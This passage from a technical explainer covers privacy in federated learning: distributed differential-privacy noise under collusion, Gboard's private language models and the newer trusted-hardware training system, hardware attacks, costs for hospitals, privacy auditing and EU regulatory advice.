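In the earlier secure aggregation example, with 100 clients, 33 colluders and a threshold of 67, any sum the server learns includes at least 34 honest clients. Each client should then add noise with a variance of 1/34 instead of 1/100. Jiang and colleagues arrive at the same figure with a general formula for the variance:

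σ²/(n − T) · t/(t − c)

Here σ² is the target variance, n is the number of clients, T is the number that may drop out, t is the secure aggregation threshold and c is the number that may collude. Far less collusion is expected in large phone networks. With 10,000 clients, a threshold of 6,700 and 100 colluders, the second factor raises the variance by only 1.5%. This calculation fails if the server can fill the cohort with fake clients, which need not add noise.

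In a small group, one curious member can noticeably weaken the protection. If three hospitals each add a third of the noise variance, any of them can subtract its own share, and the noise protecting the other two then has a standard deviation of 0.82 instead of 1. Some earlier designs were much weaker because all clients generated the same noise from a shared seed. Kairouz and colleagues point out that a single curious client could then remove all of it.

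*Combining Homomorphic Encryption and Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (2026) considers the case in which the server colludes with all clients but one. If only the server adds noise, the colluding parties can subtract it and recover the remaining client's exact update. If every client contributes encrypted noise, the colluding parties can remove only their own, so the honest client's noise still partly hides its update.

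Another solution is to generate noise that nobody knows. Capano and colleagues describe systems in which several servers jointly draw one noise value by secure computation, so no participant can subtract its share. This avoids the extra noise but takes more computation and communication, and it requires that the servers not all collude.

*Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (2025) uses pairwise noise that cancels in the sum, like the masks in secure aggregation, plus some independent noise from every client. The server sees each client's noisy message, and the paper proves a privacy guarantee against a server that colludes with a limited number of clients. Unlike the masks, the pairwise noise does not make every possible message equally likely, so the guarantee depends on how large the pairwise noise is.

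### What each observer can learn

The table compares the arrangements, assuming an honest-but-curious server that does not collude with clients. "Limited" means that differential privacy limits what the observer can learn about any one client. How strict that limit is depends on the privacy budget.

| Arrangement | Server | Fellow client | Outsider with the finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | Every client's exact update | The exact average of the others' updates, if it sees successive models | Anything the model has memorised |
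| Secure aggregation alone | The exact sum | Same as with no protection | Same as with no protection |
| Server-added noise alone | Every client's exact clipped update | Limited | Limited |
| Secure aggregation and server-added noise | The exact sum of clipped updates | Limited | Limited |
| Local noise | Every client's update, but with heavy noise: limited | Limited | Limited |
| Secure aggregation and distributed noise | Only the noisy sum: limited | Limited, but it can subtract its own noise | Limited |

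Secure aggregation with server-added noise can be a reasonable choice if clients trust the server with the exact sum. Server-added noise also works better than client-added noise with DP-FTRL's correlated noise, because whoever adds the new noise must know the earlier noise to cancel part of it, and the phones in one round may not take part in the next.

Google's earlier system used distributed noise because, as Daly and colleagues explain, the server was untrusted and could read whatever clients uploaded.

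A malicious server could leave out any noise it was meant to add, which would also remove the protection against outsiders. It cannot remove local noise. With distributed noise, clients depend on the cryptography and on enough other clients adding their shares. If the server could break the masks in the example with 10,000 clients, it would see each update with noise of only 0.01. Both methods also depend on the client software, which the server's operator often writes, adding the noise.

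## What have private systems achieved in practice, and at what cost?

Google's keyboard app, Gboard, has used secure aggregation, differential privacy and, most recently, trusted hardware. Google has strengthened the privacy guarantees of its small language models without making them noticeably less useful, but this took millions of phones and a lot of extra computation. Hospitals have far fewer participants, so their models lose more accuracy under a comparable guarantee.

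### Gboard's first private models

Google first tested federated learning in Gboard in 2017, but the models had no formal differential privacy guarantee until 2022, according to Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (2024). In *Two Models are Better than One* (2022), Suliman and Leith attacked federated training of Gboard's next-word model. They recovered the words a user had typed, with high accuracy, as well as their order, even though the text stayed on the phone. Training on small batches and adding local noise did not stop the attack.

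In *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained more than 20 Gboard models with DP-FTRL, which correlates the noise across rounds and does not need phones to be selected at random. The models had 2.4 to 6.4 million parameters and predicted the next word or ranked candidate words while the user typed. Each round used at least 6,500 phones and a noise multiplier of 7. Google then made differential privacy a condition for launching any new neural language model in Gboard.

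The large cohorts made this much noise practical. The server divides the noise by the number of phones, so 500 phones with a noise multiplier of 0.54 and 6,500 phones with a multiplier of 7 have almost the same noise in the average update. In tests on several languages, final accuracy with the larger cohort was similar or slightly better. Making the noise multiplier 13 times as high greatly strengthens the privacy guarantee, but 13 times as many phones had to train in each round.

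With a small population, the same phones have to take part more often, which weakens the privacy guarantee. Portugal had an estimated 0.83 million eligible phones, each of which could take part up to eight times in 530 rounds, with a privacy budget ρ of 1.86 (in zCDP, where lower is stronger). Brazil had about 16.6 million phones, each of which could take part at most three times in 3,600 rounds, with a ρ of 0.45.

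Xu and colleagues compared the new models with the ones already in use on real users' phones. These are some of the results for next-word prediction:

| Language | Previous model | Change in suggestions picked | Change in accuracy | ρ of new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | Based on counts of word sequences | +8.28% | +12.49% | 0.48 |
| Spanish (Spain) | Neural network with ρ of 0.81 | +0.29% | +0.48% | 0.35 |
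| English (US) | Neural network without differential privacy | −0.39% | +0.11% | 1.31 |
| English (India) | Neural network without differential privacy | +0.19% | +0.40% | 1.14 |
| Portuguese (Brazil) | Neural network without differential privacy | +0.18% | +0.29% | 0.45 |

The last three rows suggest that differential privacy had very little downside for users, but they do not isolate the effect of the noise because the new models were also trained on public web text first. In one test, this reduced private training by about 1,000 rounds. The stated budgets also leave out the privacy loss from what the paper calls a modest amount of tuning.

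Only two of these models, for US English and for Spanish in Spain, also used secure aggregation, which made training "notably slower". The server added the noise for every model, so the differential privacy guarantee did not limit what the server could see.

### Sending encrypted data instead of updates

Google was already considering trusted hardware in 2023, when Zhang and colleagues wrote in *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* that they expected it to play a larger role as models grew. In *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024), Eichner, Ramage and colleagues argued that cryptographic aggregation was hard to scale, was vulnerable to fake clients and did not offer the best balance of privacy and accuracy.

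The system that Daly and colleagues announced in October 2026 uses trusted execution environments (TEEs), the hardware-isolated areas that can prove which program they run. It works as follows:

1. The phone prepares the data needed for a task and fetches an encryption key from a key service, which itself runs in TEEs.
2. The phone checks that a public log lists both the key service's software and an access policy. The policy contains the complete Python program that may process the data, along with fingerprints of the software that will run it.
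3. The phone encrypts its data, ties it to the policy and uploads it.
4. The key service gives the decryption keys only to a TEE that runs the listed software.
5. This TEE runs the program and can pass work to others after checking their software.
6. The program trains the model, adds noise and releases the noisy model.

The keys also expire after a set period, such as 30 days, although Daly and colleagues describe the enforcement of this limit as best-effort.

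Privacy in this system depends on the hardware rather than on sending parameters instead of data. The phone uploads the data that federated learning was designed to keep on it, and the hardware hides both that data and the gradients computed from it. As long as the hardware is secure, a curious operator cannot see any individual update or exact sum to attack. The program can add noise once, to the sum, so the model is as accurate as it would be with a trusted server, and the phones do not have to coordinate masks.

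However, adding the noise is up to the program's author, not the hardware, and outsiders have to read the program to check it. To illustrate the programming interface, Daly and colleagues print a short program that adds a random whole number between −10 and 10 to a running total before releasing it. The hardware could run this program exactly as written, but the program would not give meaningful differential privacy because it does not limit how much one person can add to the total. An observer who knew the rest of the total could always detect a contribution of more than 20.

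A company can also load a secret data-processing step while the program runs. The public part of the program then has to guarantee privacy no matter what the secret step does, for example by processing each user's data separately and clipping the result.

### More phones and a smaller privacy budget

In the earlier system, a phone had to be idle, charging and on wi-fi when the server needed it, and stay that way until it finished training. Over 38 days, 35.5 million phones were available at some point to train a Japanese model, but only 8.5 million contributed. The server never gave a task to 20.5 million of them, and another 6.5 million received one but never completed it. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used them all.

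Having the uploads in advance also lets the program spread each phone's contributions as far apart as possible. For an English model, 5,000 rounds with 6,500 phones each required 32.5 million contributions. The program had 11.8 million uploads, so it needed each one at most three times. Daly and colleagues compared the two systems at this point in training:

| | Earlier system | New system |
|---|---|---|
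| Most rounds one phone could have joined | 8 | 3 |
| Fewest rounds between two contributions | 561 | 1,822 |
| Noise multiplier needed for a ρ of 0.232 | 9.54 | 5.16 |

The new system therefore needed little more than half the noise for the same guarantee.

Google then tested an English model on real users, with 3.5 million phones in each group. The best model from the new system had a ρ of 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the model already in use. Typing speed and the share of words users corrected did not change noticeably. Training took three weeks instead of two months.

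For Gaussian noise, μ = √(2ρ), so the two budgets correspond to a μ of about 0.66 and 1.13. The Gaussian curve then gives the values of ε and the highest true-positive rate that any membership attack could reach:

| | New model | Previous model |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | 0.215 | 0.641 |
| ε at δ = 0.00001 | 2.7 | 5.1 |
| ε at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ | 4.1 | 7.5 |
| Highest true-positive rate at 1% false positives | 4.7% | 11.6% |

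An attacker who wrongly flags 99 of 9,900 non-members would correctly flag, on average, fewer than five of 100 members with the new model and fewer than 12 with the old one. This is a real improvement, but the new ε is still above 1, the value Near and Darais call conservative, and the privacy unit is a device rather than a person.

Daly and colleagues recalculated the older model's privacy budget as if it had used the newer type of correlated noise, so the threefold difference does not come from a change in the noise method. They tried only one combination of cohort size and number of rounds for each model, and better settings might improve the results.

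### What could go wrong with trusted hardware

So far, Google has used the system only to train models with up to 10 million parameters, on as few as 14 machines. Much larger models would probably need graphics processors inside the trusted environment and faster communication between machines. The results therefore do not show that the system can train a language model with billions of parameters at a similar cost.

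The hardware also has known weaknesses. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, describes TEE.fail, a three-minute attack that defeats the protection in recent AMD and Intel processors, including the two technologies that Google's system uses. The attacker needs physical access to the machine and control of the core of its operating system. The company that runs the data centre has both, though an outside hacker rarely would. Schneier points out that physical access is exactly the threat this hardware is supposed to withstand.

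A successful attack could also do more damage than before. Someone who broke into the old server could capture updates or their sums, but an attacker who defeated the new system's hardware might obtain the raw text of millions of people, which the noise in the released model would not protect. Google Research's *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* makes a similar reservation about an earlier system that used trusted hardware to find new words people type, describing its privacy properties as "subject to the correctness of" the hardware.

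Even with sound hardware, mistakes in the surrounding software can undermine the protection. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes an example in WhatsApp, which uses trusted hardware to run AI features on users' messages. The hardware issues a report that proves which software is running, but phones could not distinguish a new report from an old one. An attacker who broke into the hardware once could have kept replaying its report from a fake server, and phones would have sent their messages to that server. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, addressed the problem after the auditors raised it.

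Google's public log lets anyone inspect the programs in this way, even without owning a phone that takes part. But the log protects users only if competent people read it. A phone that finds a program in the log has confirmed only that Google published it, not that it adds enough noise.

### Why noise costs hospitals more

If ten hospitals used Gboard's noise multiplier of 7 for a guarantee that covers each hospital's entire dataset, the noise in the average of their updates would have a standard deviation of 0.7 times the clipping limit in every parameter. With 6,500 phones, it is about 0.001 times the limit. The hospitals would also take part in every round, so their privacy loss would build up faster.

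Hospitals can instead protect individual patients by clipping each patient's gradient during local training. If each of the ten hospitals uses 64 patients per step, the noise is spread over 640 patients rather than ten hospitals, but that is still only a tenth of the number of phones in a Gboard round. If each hospital adds enough noise to protect its own update, instead of adding a share of the noise and using secure aggregation to hide the individual updates, the sum contains about 3.2 times as much noise as necessary.

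One response is to accept a much weaker guarantee by using a larger privacy budget. In *Reconciling AI Performance and Data Reconstruction Resilience for Medical Imaging*, Ziller, Mueller and colleagues (2023) compared several budgets with theoretical limits and actual reconstruction attacks. They found that even very large budgets could make reconstruction impossible with negligible loss of accuracy, and concluded that training on sensitive data without any differential privacy is negligent.

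Their advice is sensible as a minimum, since adding a little noise has almost no downside and can defeat attacks that need precise gradients. But a very large ε does not rule out membership inference or protect secrets that are easy to guess.

Fine-tuning a language model with a small group can cost more accuracy, even with a weak guarantee. For DP-FedLoRA, in which each client adds its own noise, Xu, Shrestha and colleagues simulated 20 clients fine-tuning Llama 2 7B, with two taking part in each of 200 rounds. They set ε to 25. These are the scores with ordinary FedAvg and with the added noise:

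| Test | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 44.6% | 42.5% |
| BBH (reasoning) | 39.0% | 38.5% |
| CRASS (reasoning about what might have happened) | 38.1% | 22.7% |

The loss on CRASS is large, and scores on this test fell with all seven training algorithms tested. The exact size of the loss is uncertain, because almost all the scores are multiples of 1/44, which suggests the test had only 44 questions. Each question would then be worth 2.3 points.

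The privacy guarantee is also weaker than the stated ε of 25. The noise formula covers a single upload of one matrix, and the paper does not give a total for all 200 rounds. A client would take part in 20 of them on average, so simply adding up the values for one matrix gives an ε of 500. The formula is also proven only for ε below 1, and at 25 it gives too little noise.

### The price of encrypting hospital updates

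Encryption takes more computing but adds no deliberate noise. Yüksel (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Privacy-Preserving AI for Real-Time ECG Monitoring*, reports an experiment with 21,799 heart recordings from 18,869 patients. The experiment simulated hospitals by splitting a public dataset in four ways. The simulated hospitals encrypted their updates with a homomorphic scheme, which let the server combine the updates without reading them.

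| How the data was divided | Accuracy | Extra cost of encryption |
|---|---|---|
| Each site had different patients | 97.8% | 30% |
| Each site had different information about the same patients | 99.9% | 456% |
| Patients were split between sites, and one more site had heart data for all of them | 98.2% | 58% |
| A mixed split, in which one data-holding site also combined the updates | 97.1% | 1,200% |

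The first arrangement is the usual one for federated learning, and an overhead of 30% is manageable for most hospitals. The last arrangement took 13 times as much computing with encryption as without it. Yüksel concludes that such overhead limits real-time training.

Training on all the data in one place gave 98.5% accuracy, lower than the 99.9% in the second row. The arrangements must therefore differ in more than encryption, so these figures cannot be used to measure encryption's effect on accuracy. The experiment also did not use differential privacy, so nothing limited what the finished model could reveal.

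### Testing a guarantee by attack

A privacy proof applies only if the software does what the proof assumes. Developers can look for mistakes by attacking their own system, which is called privacy auditing. An auditor trains many models with a chosen record and many without it, then runs a membership attack on all of them. Rearranging the limit on membership attacks turns the attack's results into a lower limit on ε:

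ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ)/FPR)

Suppose the auditor trains 1,000 models of each kind, and the attack flags 300 of those with the record and 10 of those without it. If δ is negligible, the best estimate is that ε is at least ln(0.30/0.01), or 3.4. Allowing for random variation with 95% confidence, the true rates could be as close as 27% and 1.8%, so the auditor can conclude only that ε is at least 2.7. If the developers had claimed an ε of 1, the audit would show that their analysis or their software was wrong. If they had claimed 4, the result would be consistent with the claim but would not confirm it.

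An audit gives a lower bound on ε, while a proof gives an upper bound. If the audit's attack does no better than guessing, the lower bound is zero. This doesn't show that the system is private, because ε is at least zero for every system, and the auditor may have used a weak attack or chosen a record that happens to be easy to hide.

The number of training runs also limits how large an ε an audit can prove. Suppose a system has no privacy protection and the attack is perfect, flagging all 1,000 models trained with the record and none of those trained without it. The true false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.37%, so the auditor could prove only that ε is at least 5.6. Training thousands of models is very expensive, so auditors often plant many artificial records in one model and count how many the attack detects.

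Xu and colleagues describe a Gboard model from 2020 that Google trained with clipping and noise and then tested for memorised text. The test found no sign that the model had memorised individual users' text, but Google could not state a formal guarantee because the proof required selecting phones at random, which Google could not do. Attacks on the later DP-FTRL models could still reveal a programming error, but a failed attack would not justify claiming a smaller ε than the proof gives.

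### Advice from the European Data Protection Supervisor

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Tech Dispatch Federated Learning* (2025), written with help from the Spanish data protection authority, is the EU briefing that credits federated learning with data minimisation. It describes the technology and its risks but is not an official policy position.

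The briefing advises organisations to determine, before they build a system, whether anyone could extract information about a person from the gradients or weights that clients exchange, or from the finished model. The answer depends on the system, so organisations need to assess each case. They also need to tell people about the risks. Keeping the data local does not exempt organisations from data protection law, and they still need a legal basis for the training on each device.

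If the assessment finds a risk, the briefing suggests secure aggregation, trusted hardware, differential privacy and encryption of data stored on clients' devices. It warns that no single privacy technology is "a silver bullet" and also recommends ordinary security measures, because an attacker can target the weakest device. Phones are a particular concern because their owners usually lack the expertise and resources that organisations have.

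The briefing does not recommend a value of ε or say which attacks an assessment should include, so the organisation must make the hardest decisions itself. It also lists secure aggregation and differential privacy side by side, although only differential privacy limits what the finished model reveals.

Google's new system does not fit the briefing's description of federated learning, in which raw data stays on the device. It also brings back a central store, though of encrypted uploads. An organisation that copies this design would therefore have to base its assessment on the hardware, the key service and the published programs.
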